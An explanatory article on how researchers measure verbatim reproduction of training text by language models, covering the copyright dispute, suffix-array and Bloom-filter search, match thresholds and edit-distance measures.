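# Measuring how often language models repeat training text in ordinary use

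## What counts as unprompted reproduction, and what does an estimate of it consist of?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from enormous collections of existing text, and they sometimes repeat that text word for word. Reproduction is unprompted when the user wasn't trying to obtain the repeated passage, as when someone asks for a cover letter or an explanation of the tides and the answer includes a stretch of somebody else's web page. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term used in the research literature, "non-adversarial reproduction".

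How often models reproduce training text became a public dispute on 27 December 2023, when The New York Times sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft for copyright infringement. The complaint showed a model continuing Times articles almost verbatim for hundreds of words. OpenAI (2024) replied in a blog post on 8 January, calling such "regurgitation" a "rare bug" and accusing the newspaper of manipulating its prompts, but gave no rate. Much of the research since then has tried to measure how rare it is, and Aerni and colleagues cite OpenAI's position as one of their reasons for starting their study.

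That number matters to users because they may unknowingly pass on copied passages if they assume an answer is new text. Developers need it to judge whether their safeguards work, and rightsholders want it as evidence. The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026) names the extent of regurgitation as one of two key issues in the case. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the court had accepted 56 briefs from outside parties and had not yet decided whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, an exception in US copyright law. The number is also relevant to regulators. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) points out that European Union rules require model providers to protect personal data and assess copyright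 risks.

### How a passage gets into a model and out again

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. The model is a large set of numbers called parameters, or weights, and the training corpus is the full collection of text used to train it. At each position in the corpus, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of "The dog barked at the", after which a trained model may assign a higher probability to "cat" than to "chair" or "moon".

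The program uses the same predictions to write. Starting from the user's prompt, it picks a next token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. If it always picks the most probable token, the same prompt should give the same answer each time. Many systems instead draw tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, so one prompt can produce many different answers.

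Nothing in this procedure files documents away as a database would. Training can nevertheless raise the probabilities along one particular passage so far that hardly any other continuation remains in play. Lemley and Cooper compare the result to a loaded die that lands on three 95% of the time. The effect compounds, because the chance of writing out a whole passage of *n* tokens is the product of the chances at each step:

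P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose the passage is 50 tokens long. If the original token has a probability of 99% at every step, random sampling will produce the entire passage about 60% of the time. At 50% per step, which is still a confident guess for ordinary prose, the chance falls to roughly one in a quadrillion. A long exact match is therefore strong evidence that the model memorized the passage during training, while a short one is weak evidence.

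This kind of storage is called memorisation, and it varies greatly between texts. Lemley and Cooper describe an experiment in which Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta released for download, generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short snippet of its opening. A similar procedure with Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, produced plausible prose that did not follow the book. OpenAI's blog post and the academic literature agree that text is more likely to be memorised if it occurs many times in a training corpus, which explains part of such differences.

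A model can memorise a passage without ever reproducing it. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines a passage as memorised when somebody could reconstruct from the model, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it. Memorisation happens during training, and reproduction happens later, when the model writes the passage into an answer. If a model reproduces a long passage that nobody supplied, it must have memorised that passage. The US Copyright Office reasons in the same way, according to Mondaq's *Copyright Office stakes out position on use of works for AI training*, holding that text which a model repeats without having received it as input must exist in some form in the weights. The absence of such passages from a set of answers doesn't show that the model has memorised nothing, so an estimate of unprompted reproduction, which measures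 behaviour, can be low for a model that has memorised a great deal.

### Common phrases, extraction and the ground between

Any fluent text overlaps with earlier text. Aerni and colleagues mention "to the best of my understanding" as an idiom that a model has to know to write English, and nobody would call its appearance copying. Extraction is at the opposite extreme. Someone designs prompts to make a model output memorised text, for instance by supplying the opening of an article and asking for the rest. Extraction can produce very long passages, but it is open to the objection that the person who wrote the prompt did the copying. Cooper and Grimmelmann recount that the economist Tyler Cowen mocked the Times's complaint in those terms, saying that if you measure a toothpick in just the right way and convert the result into binary and then into English, the toothpick too "contains" the day's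 lead article.

Passages repeated in answers to ordinary requests fall between idiom and extraction. They are longer than a stock phrase, and nobody was trying to extract them. Cowen's objection carries little weight here, because a user who asked for a travel blog post did not encode anyone's article in the request. To isolate these cases, Aerni and colleagues used what they call benign prompts, which serve a realistic task and are not designed to extract training data. On average, 8–15% of the chatbot text produced from these prompts lay inside strings of at least 50 characters that also appear on the web.

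"Unprompted" here means that the user didn't ask for the text to be reproduced, though nearly every answer in daily use follows a prompt of some kind. Researchers also run models with no input beyond a marker for the start of a document. This is prompt-free generation, a laboratory setting that Barmina and colleagues report separately from their tests with natural sentences. Unprompted reproduction is harder to separate from extraction. Someone who asks a chatbot for the exact wording of a software licence has a realistic task in mind but has also asked for a copy. Conversation logs record the request but not the motive behind it, so a count drawn from them can include passages that users wanted, unless somebody reads the prompts.

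Inconsistent use of the word "regurgitation" adds to the confusion. Cooper and Grimmelmann use it for any near-exact copy in a model's output, whatever the user intended, so extraction is a special case. Lemley and Cooper reserve it for unintentional reproduction and say its frequency is "poorly understood". Aerni and colleagues cite earlier research that applied it to text obtained by attack. A "regurgitation rate" in a court filing or press report could refer to any of these three quantities.

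### Text from the parameters and text from a search

Copied text in a chatbot's answer does not always come from the model's parameters. Many chatbots can search the web, and when they do, software inserts text from the fetched pages into the model's context, the material the model processes while it writes. The model can then copy a sentence from those pages even if it never encountered that sentence in training. Rijo (2026) observes in *Explaining regurgitation* that the output looks identical either way. One of Rijo's examples is a complaint that CNN filed in May 2026 against the search company Perplexity, whose browser assistant allegedly reproduced text from a paywalled article.

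A developer can reduce copying from the parameters by changing the training corpus or procedure, whereas copying from fetched pages depends on the search feature and how the product uses its results. The two kinds of copying also raise different legal questions, and the parties in the Times case distinguish between them. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats the trained model and Browse, its web-browsing service, as two technologies with separate defences. In their motion of July 2026, the publishers asked the court for a finding of "substantial and systematic grounding on and regurgitation of" their material, where "grounding" refers to answers that draw on retrieved text. OpenAI has since accused the publishers of mixing up training with browsing, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment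 motion* (2026).

The wording of an answer cannot show whether a copied passage came from the model's parameters or from a search result. Dates can help, since an article published after the training data ended cannot have come from the parameters. A record of whether the search feature ran helps more. Copied text can also come from the user. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot to repeat the first sentence of *Harry Potter* and supplies the sentence. Its appearance in the answer is no evidence of memorisation, so careful studies exclude text that was already in the prompt.

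### Five choices behind every estimate

Every published rate rests on decisions about prompts, model, corpus, match threshold and division.

Researchers can write everyday requests themselves, gather them from forums, or take them from logs of real conversations. Barmina and colleagues drew one of their sets from a public collection of everyday sentences and state that their inputs are not a sample of real user queries. Such a set lets researchers control what the model receives, but it reflects actual use less closely.

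The choice of what to test matters as much, whether it is a base model, an assistant or a commercial product. A base model is trained only to continue text, and further training turns it into an assistant. A commercial product adds more software to the assistant, which may include an output filter that blocks or alters responses matching known text. Lemley and Cooper note that a product may never return a passage that its underlying model has memorised. A product can therefore have a low rate of reproduction even if the model inside it has a high one.

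An estimate also requires a body of text to search for matches. The companies behind the leading chatbots keep their training corpora secret, so outside researchers usually substitute a proxy corpus, a large collection of public web text. A proxy misses matches with training documents it lacks. It can also contain pages the model never trained on, and a match with one of those may be a coincidence. A party to a lawsuit typically searches only for its own works, so its results don't cover reproduction of other text. Barmina and colleagues avoided the need for a proxy by testing three models whose complete training data is public.

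The match threshold is the minimum length, and sometimes the minimum similarity, at which shared text counts as reproduction. Aerni and colleagues use 50 characters. Cooper defends 50 tokens, roughly 37 words, as the field's standard for claiming that a model has memorised something. Some researchers accept only exact matches, while others tolerate a changed word or comma.

Finally, a rate needs a denominator. The rate can be the share of all characters that match, the share of all responses that contain a match, or the share of all conversations that contain a match.

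An invented example shows how much these decisions matter. A user asks how to store a cordless drill over the winter, and a chatbot gives a 200-word answer that includes the line "Store the batteries in a cool, dry place away from direct sunlight." Those 12 words (66 characters, including spaces and the comma) also appear on a manufacturer's web page, and nothing else in the answer matches anything.

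| Corpus and match threshold | Division | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus includes the page; at least 50 characters | Matching words by all words | 12 of 200, or 6% |
| Corpus includes the page; at least 50 characters | Answers with a match by all answers | 1 of 1, or 100% |
| Corpus includes the page; at least 50 tokens | Either | 0% |
| Corpus lacks the page; any threshold that ignores shorter phrases | Either | 0% |

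The remaining choices can also change the result. If the user had pasted the manufacturer's page into the prompt, a careful study would not count the sentence. If the conversation had ten responses and only this one contained a match, the rate would be 10% of responses but 100% of conversations. All of these figures are valid, but none shows that the model memorised the sentence, which thousands of people could have written independently.

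Real audits show the same sensitivity. *Mimir* (2026), a report on a small language model of that name, describes a test with 1,000 ordinary prompts in Danish and English. In one comparison, it found a single match of 50 tokens or more and reported a rate of 0.000056%, dividing by the roughly 1.8 million training documents searched. Dividing by the 1,000 prompts instead gives 0.1%, nearly 1,800 times as much. The best-known figures for chatbots differ even more. Aerni and colleagues' 8–15% is a share of characters, checked against a broad collection of web text. The 24 cases reported by OpenAI's expert are a count from 20 million ChatGPT conversations, checked against the works of the publishers suing the company.

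## How is model output searched for in trillions of words of text?

To measure reproduction, researchers have to find every passage in a model's answers that also occurs somewhere in terabytes of text, without knowing in advance where a copied passage begins or ends. An answer of L tokens contains L(L + 1)/2 stretches of consecutive tokens. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the answers averaged 458 tokens and the model's training data held 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. An answer of that length contains about 105,000 stretches, and reading through the whole collection for each one would be far too slow. Every practical method therefore starts with an index, a data structure built once from the collection and used for all later lookups.

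### Sorting every suffix of a text

The usual choice is a suffix array. A suffix is the part of a text that runs from some position to the end. The nine-word text "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran" has nine suffixes, one starting at each word. In alphabetical order they look like this:

| Row | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | and the cat ran |
| 2 | 8 | cat ran |
| 3 | 2 | cat saw the dog and the cat ran |
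| 4 | 5 | dog and the cat ran |
| 5 | 9 | ran |
| 6 | 3 | saw the dog and the cat ran |
| 7 | 7 | the cat ran |
| 8 | 1 | the cat saw the dog and the cat ran |
| 9 | 4 | the dog and the cat ran |

The middle column is the suffix array: 6, 8, 2, 5, 9, 3, 7, 1, 4. A program needs to store only those numbers and one copy of the text, because each number is enough to locate its suffix.

Sorting puts all suffixes that begin with the same phrase in neighbouring rows. To find "the cat", the program first looks at the middle row, row 5, which begins with "ran". "The cat" comes later in the alphabet, so the program discards rows 1 to 5 and looks near the middle of the remainder, at row 7. Rows 7 and 8 begin with "the cat", but rows 6 and 9 do not, so the phrase occurs twice, starting at words 7 and 1. This procedure, called binary search, halves the number of candidate rows at each step. Doubling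 the length of the text therefore adds only one step, and searching a trillion tokens takes about 40 steps.

Even a failed search can show how much of a phrase's beginning occurs in the text. "The cat slept" does not occur, but alphabetically it would belong between row 8 ("the cat saw") and row 9 ("the dog and"). No other row can share a longer beginning with it than these two neighbours do, so comparing it with them shows that its longest matching beginning is "the cat". OLMoTrace uses this to find the longest match from a given position with one search, instead of trying one word, then two, then three.

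### From nine words to five trillion tokens

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built suffix arrays for four public text collections totalling 5 trillion tokens. They wanted to predict the next word of a text by counting what had followed the same words elsewhere, but their search engine, infini-gram, is now the basis of tools for tracing model output. It stores each token as a two-byte number and adds a five-byte position, so the index takes 7 bytes per token. One machine with 128 processors took about 48 hours to index a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens. Because sorting requires the text to be in working memory, the engine splits a large collection into parts, or shards, indexes each one separately and adds up the counts.

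On that collection, infini-gram took about 20 milliseconds on average to count the occurrences of a phrase, whether the phrase had two tokens or 1,000. The index is too big for working memory, so it stays on disk, and disk reads limit its speed. For OLMoTrace, Liu and colleagues calculate that each token of an answer requires 960 disk reads, because the search takes 40 steps, with two reads per step, in each of 12 shards. At 80,000 reads per second, searching a 100-token answer takes 1.2 seconds.

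### From single lookups to a list of copied passages

OLMoTrace is an interactive tool from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that publishes its models' training data. It shows users which parts of an answer occur word for word in that data. Finding the matches and their documents took 4.46 seconds per answer on average. Barmina and colleagues had 200,000 texts to check, and only a wrapper around the search engine was public, so they rebuilt the procedure from its published description. Their version, SimpleTrace, works in four steps.

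It first finds the longest span that starts at each token of the answer and occurs verbatim in the corpus. It then removes every span that lies inside another. Suppose the corpus is the nine-word text above and the answer is "dog and the cat saw". Two spans remain, "dog and the cat" and "the cat saw", which share the words "the cat".

Most answers yield many such spans, and many are stock phrases. SimpleTrace scores each span by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the corpus. A span of two tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus scores 1 in 10,000, while a span of two that each make up 0.001% scores 1 in 10 billion. The program keeps the lowest-scoring spans, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer (13 spans for a 256-token answer). In OLMoTrace, Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest spans, but these led to less relevant documents.

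Long spans score low as well, because each further token reduces the product, so this filter rarely discards a long copied passage. It would, however, understate the share of an answer that matches any of the searched text. Aerni and colleagues measured that share by looking up the longest match at every token, without such a filter.

For each remaining span, SimpleTrace fetches up to ten documents that contain it, choosing at random if there are more. It then merges overlapping spans, but only if the combined text also occurs in the corpus. In the example, it would leave the two spans separate because "dog and the cat saw" occurs nowhere. OLMoTrace merges all overlapping spans, so it would highlight the five words as one passage. This does little harm when the text is only displayed to a reader, but a measurement of copying would then include a passage that no document contains.

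Indexing takes the most computing time and storage. The largest corpus in the study, about 6 trillion tokens, required a 52-terabyte index and 60,000–70,000 CPU hours, or roughly three weeks on a machine with 128 processors. To test SimpleTrace, Barmina and colleagues took 90 documents from their three indexed corpora and made four queries from each: the document itself (up to 1,000 tokens) and 128-token excerpts from its start, middle and end. SimpleTrace found the exact text of all 360 queries and retrieved the original document for 357. The other three texts each occurred in more than ten documents, and every document retrieved for them contained the text. This is good evidence that the program does not miss exact copies, though the test did not include altered copies.

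Small differences in the rules affect which text a tool highlights. OLMoTrace ends a span at the end of a sentence, while the version of SimpleTrace used in the study lets it continue to avoid splitting code and lists. In a comparison on the same model outputs, this rule accounted for 88% of the tokens that only SimpleTrace highlighted. Both tools returned the correct longest match in all 19,080 lookups tested, so their underlying searches gave identical results.

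### Smaller, faster and more tolerant indexes

An index several times the size of the text becomes impractical for the largest web collections. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a compressed relative of the suffix array that takes up 44% as much space as the text and contains enough information to reconstruct it. They indexed 46 terabytes of web text in 50 days on a single machine. Lookup is slower than with an uncompressed index because the program has to unpack parts of the index as it searches. Counting a string of 1,000 characters took 8 to 25 seconds, depending on the collection.

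*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) compares the novelty of model output with that of human writing. Its program, Rusty-DAWG, indexes a corpus of 334 billion tokens as a network of states connected by arrows. The program follows the arrows as it reads an answer and records, at each step, the length of the longest passage ending there that also occurs in the corpus. For example, if the corpus contains only "hello" and "world", the lengths for the letters of "lloyd" are 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1, because "llo" is part of "hello", "y" occurs nowhere, and "d" is part of "world". Search time does not grow with the size of the corpus, but the index needs 29 bytes per token, four times as much as infini-gram's.

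All these tools find only exact matches. One inserted comma splits a copied sentence into two shorter spans, either of which may be too short to count. The problem is worse in program code, where renaming the variables doesn't change what the code does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on excerpts of seven tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On excerpts longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked.

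*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy with a program that also finds phrases in which words have been replaced, added or left out. The program represents each word by a list of numbers that is similar for words of similar meaning. A search for "olympics gold medalist" also finds "olympic gold medallist". The number of possible variants grows rapidly with the length of the phrase, so the program builds each variant word by word and drops it once the words so far don't occur in the corpus. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches for phrases of up to ten tokens finished within 0.28 seconds, with an index of 21.6 terabytes.

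The same team tested how many exam questions that had leaked into a corpus exact search would miss. Exact search flagged 338 of 2,564 questions. Soft search flagged another 36, and manual inspection confirmed 29 of them, 18 with small changes such as an extra comma and 11 with different numbers. For exam questions, then, exact search found most of what soft search could find. Neither method would find a passage that a model had thoroughly rephrased. SoftMatcha 2 cannot even match "U.S." with "United States", because it compares single words.

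### Bloom filters

A company that wants to check every response of a popular product needs a lighter method and may not need to know where a match comes from. A Bloom filter suits this case. Marone and Van Durme (*Data Portraits*, 2023) built one for the Pile, a public training corpus of about 890 gigabytes. The filter took up 27 gigabytes, or 3% of the size of the text.

The filter is a long row of bits, all initially 0. A program cuts the corpus into consecutive 50-character chunks and passes each through several hash functions, which are formulas that turn text into random-looking numbers but always give the same number for the same text. Each number is a position in the row, and the program sets the bit there to 1. To check an answer, the program runs every 50-character window in the answer through the same functions and looks up the bits at the resulting positions. If any bit is 0, the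 window matches none of the chunks, because storing a matching chunk would have set that bit to 1. If all the bits are 1, the window probably matches a chunk, but several different chunks may have set those bits instead.

A stored chunk therefore never goes unrecognised, while a chunk that was never stored sometimes produces a false alarm. With m bits, n stored chunks and k hash functions, the chance of a false alarm is approximately

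p ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

A billion chunks hold 50 billion characters of text. At 14 bits per chunk, the filter occupies 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. With ten hash functions, kn/m is 10/14, and the formula gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.0012, or one in 830 checks. A larger filter lowers the rate. By Marone and Van Durme's figures, the Pile would need 18 gigabytes for a rate of 1%, 27 for 0.1%, and 36 for 0.01%.

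Even at a false-positive rate of 0.12%, a single hit is weak evidence of copying. An answer of 2,000 characters contains 1,951 windows, so about two of them would match falsely even if nothing had been copied. Long copies are easier to identify because consecutive chunks match at intervals of exactly 50 characters. The chance that three given windows at those intervals all match falsely is about one in 600 million. Marone and Van Durme tested their filter on New York Times articles written three years after the Pile was compiled, and found isolated hits but no runs of hits 50 characters apart. One isolated hit was a real match, but a coincidence. The name of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, with the punctuation after it, is exactly 50 characters long and also occurs in the Pile.

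The guarantee against misses applies only to stored chunks. These do not overlap, so a copied passage can include parts of two chunks without containing either in full. Only passages of at least 99 characters are certain to contain a whole chunk. The 66-character line about drill batteries in the earlier example has 17 windows of 50 characters, and a chunk begins only at every fiftieth character of the corpus. If the page occurs once, the chance of detecting the line is therefore 17 in 50, or 34%. Copies on other pages, cut at different points, would raise that chance. However, changing a single letter alters the hash of the whole chunk.

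A Bloom filter also contains no text and no record of the source. A developer can therefore release one without releasing the training corpus, but tracing a hit requires another tool. *StarCoder* (2023), a report on an open code-writing model, describes a code editor extension that checks the model's suggestions against a 26-gigabyte filter. Users can then look for the source in a full search index. The filter does not exclude generic code, so a hit may be a snippet that many programmers have written. OpenAI has reportedly also used a Bloom filter to search for reproduced text.

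### When the training corpus is secret

Aerni and colleagues used 10 terabytes of public web text up to March 2022 as their proxy corpus. They took this approach from a 2023 extraction study by Milad Nasr and colleagues.

A match with a page in this collection does not prove that the model was trained on that page. The match may be a coincidence, or the model may have learned the passage from another site that quoted it. Some of the 50-character matches in the study are distinctive, such as "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f", which occurs on only a handful of web pages. Others are stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Searching the actual training corpus would show whether the model was trained on the page, but not whether the page caused the model to produce the sentence. Liu and colleagues warn OLMoTrace users not to treat the retrieved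 documents as causes of the output.

A missing match is even weaker evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models tested, had a training cutoff of April 2024, two years after the proxy corpus ends, so the search would have missed anything it copied from newer pages. It would also have missed copies of private or licensed material that never appeared on the open web, and copies with small changes.

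Aerni and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound on reproduction from the training data, because adding the missing training documents to the proxy corpus could only add matches. Strictly, though, this makes the rates a lower bound on overlap with all existing text. They are a lower bound on overlap with the training corpus only if the matched strings also occur there, which is likely for a model trained on much of the public web but impossible for outsiders to check. The rates are not guaranteed to be a lower bound on memorised text, because coincidental matches may outnumber the memorised passages that the search misses.

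### Text copied from the user's own prompt

A search also finds passages that the chatbot copied from the prompt. To correct for this, Aerni and colleagues find the longest string that each match shares with the prompt and subtract its length from the match's. They count the match only if at least 50 characters remain.

In the invented example below, the prompt contains a 60-character quotation, and the answer repeats it. In the other rows, the answer also reproduces more of a web page that contains the quotation.

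| What the answer shares with the web page | Length of match | Shared with prompt | Remainder | Characters counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The quotation only | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| The quotation and the next 40 characters | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| The quotation and the next 70 characters | 130 | 60 | 70 | 130 |

In the last row, the whole match counts, including the 60 characters that the user supplied, because a quotation inside a much longer copied passage probably did not come from the prompt, unlike a quotation on its own. Subtracting the overlap with the prompt also shortens unrelated matches by a few characters, since almost any English sentence shares something with the prompt, if only "the" and the spaces around it. The effective threshold is therefore slightly above 50.

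Researchers who choose their own prompts can first discard any that appear in the training corpus. Barmina and colleagues started with 2,000 short, everyday English sentences written by volunteers and, for the largest corpus, removed 826 that occurred there in full. Studies of logged conversations can't do the same without distorting the sample, since people do paste existing text into chatbots.

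## How long and how exact must a match be to count?

A search tool can report every string that an answer shares with a corpus, down to single words, so the measured rate of repetition depends on which matches are counted. Changing the minimum length or the tolerance for small edits can change that rate more than tenfold.

### Minimum lengths and the reasons for them

Research on extraction usually counts exact matches of at least 50 tokens, the threshold used by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues in 2021 and Milad Nasr and colleagues in 2023. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains that an exact match of this length, about 38 words, is extremely unlikely unless the model memorised the text. This matters most when the training corpus is secret. A model can only memorise text it was trained on, so claiming that ChatGPT memorised a passage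 also means claiming that the passage was in its corpus. Nasr and colleagues could not inspect that corpus, so they had to rely on the length of the match as evidence for both claims.

Katherine Lee and colleagues applied the same length to single tokens. They count a token as memorised if it lies anywhere in a 50-token string from the training data, according to the survey *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (2023). Like the overlap rate, this gives a share of text rather than a number of passages. Barmina and colleagues describe another test from the literature that requires only 32 tokens.

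Aerni and colleagues chose 50 characters, partly because ordinary prompts lead to less reproduction than attacks do. They regard this length as a compromise between wanted and unwanted memorisation, since the matches include both rare strings and stock phrases. The matched strings were somewhat more predictable than unmatched strings of the same length, with a median perplexity of 282 against 370. Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns lower probabilities to a text. The gap is consistent with a mixture of clichés and rarer text, but it isn't enough to work out the proportions.

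Developers of output filters also have to consider that a low threshold blocks harmless text. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot lets users block suggestions that match public code. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, put the filter's threshold at about 150 characters, though GitHub had not published the exact mechanism. Their own experimental filter checked sequences of only ten tokens, and they acknowledge that it also blocks common phrases of that length.

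In The New York Times's lawsuit, an expert for Microsoft counted matches of at least 30 words. That is slightly longer than Copilot's 150 characters and slightly shorter than 50 tokens.

| Threshold | Where it applies | Tokens | Words | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | Experimental output filter | 10 | 8 | 40 |
| 50 characters | Study of everyday chatbot answers | 12 | 9 | 50 |
| 32 tokens | Some memorisation tests | 32 | 24 | 130 |
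| 150 characters | Copilot's filter in 2022 | 36 | 27 | 150 |
| 30 words | Microsoft's court expert | 40 | 30 | 165 |
| 50 tokens | Most extraction research | 50 | 38 | 205 |
| 100 words, nearly exact | Extraction of whole books | 133 | 100 | 550 |

The conversions are rough and assume English prose with three quarters of a word per token and 5.5 characters per word, including the space. They make 50 tokens about 206 characters, while Aerni and colleagues equate 50 tokens with 150–200 characters. A passage's length in tokens also depends on the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, which differs between models. Barmina and colleagues measured every match with Llama 2's tokeniser, whichever model had produced the text.

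Fifty tokens is about four times as long as 50 characters, though the two are easy to confuse. Requiring a longer match doesn't remove everything uninteresting, because a software licence that appears on thousands of pages passes every threshold in the table.

### How quickly matches disappear with length

Aerni and colleagues pooled the answers from all the models in their study and counted how many shared a string of a given length with text on the web. Almost every answer shared a string of 30 characters, about 2.5% shared one of 100 characters (some 18 words), and about 0.01% shared one of 1,000 characters (some 180 words).

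The 30-word and 50-token thresholds fall between the last two points. A straight line between those points on logarithmic axes suggests that a 30-word rule (about 165 characters) would count about 0.75% of answers, and a 50-token rule (about 200 characters) about 0.5%. These are rough guesses, because the real curve may bend.

The same curve helps explain the overlap rate of 8–15%. If only 2.5% of answers contain a match of 100 characters or more, those answers can add at most about 2.5 percentage points to the average, even if they are entirely copied. Most of the overlap must therefore come from answers whose longest match is 50 to 99 characters (roughly 9 to 18 words), the range in which idioms and memorised text are hardest to tell apart.

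Barmina and colleagues also report the average length of the longest match in each output, which requires no threshold. When they gave models ordinary sentences to continue, the average was 13–18 tokens, or roughly 55–75 characters. They tested different models on different corpora, but the result suggests that a threshold of 50 characters is close to the typical longest match. If so, a small change to the threshold could change the count considerably.

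Even a rule that sounds strict needs a minimum length. Barmina and colleagues counted outputs that appear in full in a training document. When the prompts were ordinary sentences, most of these outputs were short, such as "Thank you!". Once the team required at least 50 tokens, no more than 0.03% of the outputs qualified.

### Measuring small differences

Edit distance measures how much two texts differ, so a changed comma no longer ends a match. The most common version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The units can be characters, words or tokens.

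A program calculates the distance by comparing longer and longer beginnings of the two texts. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first *i* words of a copy and the first *j* words of the original. If one of the two beginnings is empty, the distance is the number of words in the other. In all other cases,

D(i, j) = min { D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1, D(i − 1, j − 1) + c }

where c is 0 if word *i* of the copy is the same as word *j* of the original, and 1 if it is not. The three options correspond to deleting a word from the copy, inserting a word from the original, and keeping or replacing a word. The table below compares the copy "the old cat ran" (rows) with the original "the cat ran off" (columns).

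| | (empty) | the | cat | ran | off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| old | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| cat | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ran | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The bottom right cell shows a distance of 2, one for deleting "old" and one for adding "off". *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) also uses Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two texts of equal length differ. Here it is 3, because the extra word shifts all the words after it. Levenshtein distance is the better measure for copied text, which often contains an added or missing word. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) describes how to convert it to a percentage by dividing it by the length of the longer text. In the example,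 this gives 2 out of 4, or 50%.

Another measure is the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Here it is "the cat ran". The longest common substring allows no gaps, so it is only "cat ran". Because gaps can be any length, two long texts on unrelated subjects may share a long subsequence of words like "the" and "of". The measure is therefore most useful for short texts, or with a limit on gap length.

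Ippolito and colleagues used BLEU, a score from machine translation research. BLEU measures what share of the single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences in one text also occur in the other. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and penalizes texts that are too short. The team counted a continuation as a near copy if it scored above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also calculated the edit distance in characters, relative to length.

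Google uses prefix tests and edit distance in its reports on Gemma, a family of models that anyone can download. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes a test that gives the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages and compares its continuation with the next 50. The text is "exactly memorized" if all 50 tokens match and "approximately memorized" if the edit distance is at most 10%. The newer *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) contains no memorisation rate, only a remark that Google filtered the training data to reduce "the risk of recitation".

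### Finding edited passages in a long text

A limit of 10% suits a continuation of 50 tokens. It does not suit an output of several thousand words in which copied passages alternate with new text, because the new text alone would exceed the limit. Ahmed and colleagues, who tried to extract whole books from commercial chatbots, developed a measure for this case called near-verbatim recall:

near-verbatim recall = m / |B|

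Here |B| is the number of words in the book and m is the number of those words that the output reproduces in long, nearly exact passages. To find m, a program first looks for the longest run of words that occurs in both texts. It then repeats the search in the text before and after that run until it has a list of matching blocks in book order.

Next, the program merges neighbouring blocks if no more than two words separate them in either text and the two gaps differ by at most one word. It then discards blocks still shorter than 20 words. A second round allows gaps of up to ten words, with a difference of up to three, and keeps only blocks of at least 100 words. The words in the gaps never count towards m.

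The 100-word requirement is about two and a half times the usual 50 tokens. Ahmed and colleagues preferred missing some copied text to counting a coincidence. Their method also misses passages that appear out of order, and it counts a passage only once if the output repeats it. Near-verbatim recall therefore tends to be too low. The measure also depends on the book's length, since 400 copied words make up 10% of a 4,000-word story but only 0.4% of a 100,000-word novel.

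### One passage under different rules

Suppose a chatbot reproduces a 120-word passage from a web page but replaces every fifteenth word with one that is not in the original. This leaves eight exact runs of 14 words, each about 77 characters long at 5.5 characters per word.

| Rule | Result for this passage | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 characters, exact | Eight runs of about 77 characters | Yes, in pieces |
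| At least 150 characters, exact | Longest run: about 77 characters | No |
| At least 30 words, exact | Longest run: 14 words | No |
| At least 50 tokens, exact | Longest run: about 19 tokens | No |
| Edit distance of at most 10% | 8 of 120 words, or 6.7% | Yes |
| BLEU above 0.75 | 0.84 | Yes |
| Merged blocks of at least 100 words | One block with 112 matching words | Yes |

The longest common subsequence has 112 of the 120 words, a similarity of 93%. Most readers would probably call this passage copied, yet three of the four exact rules count none of it. Evenly spread changes are the worst case for exact rules. If all eight changed words were together at the end, an exact run of 112 words would remain and every rule in the table would count it.

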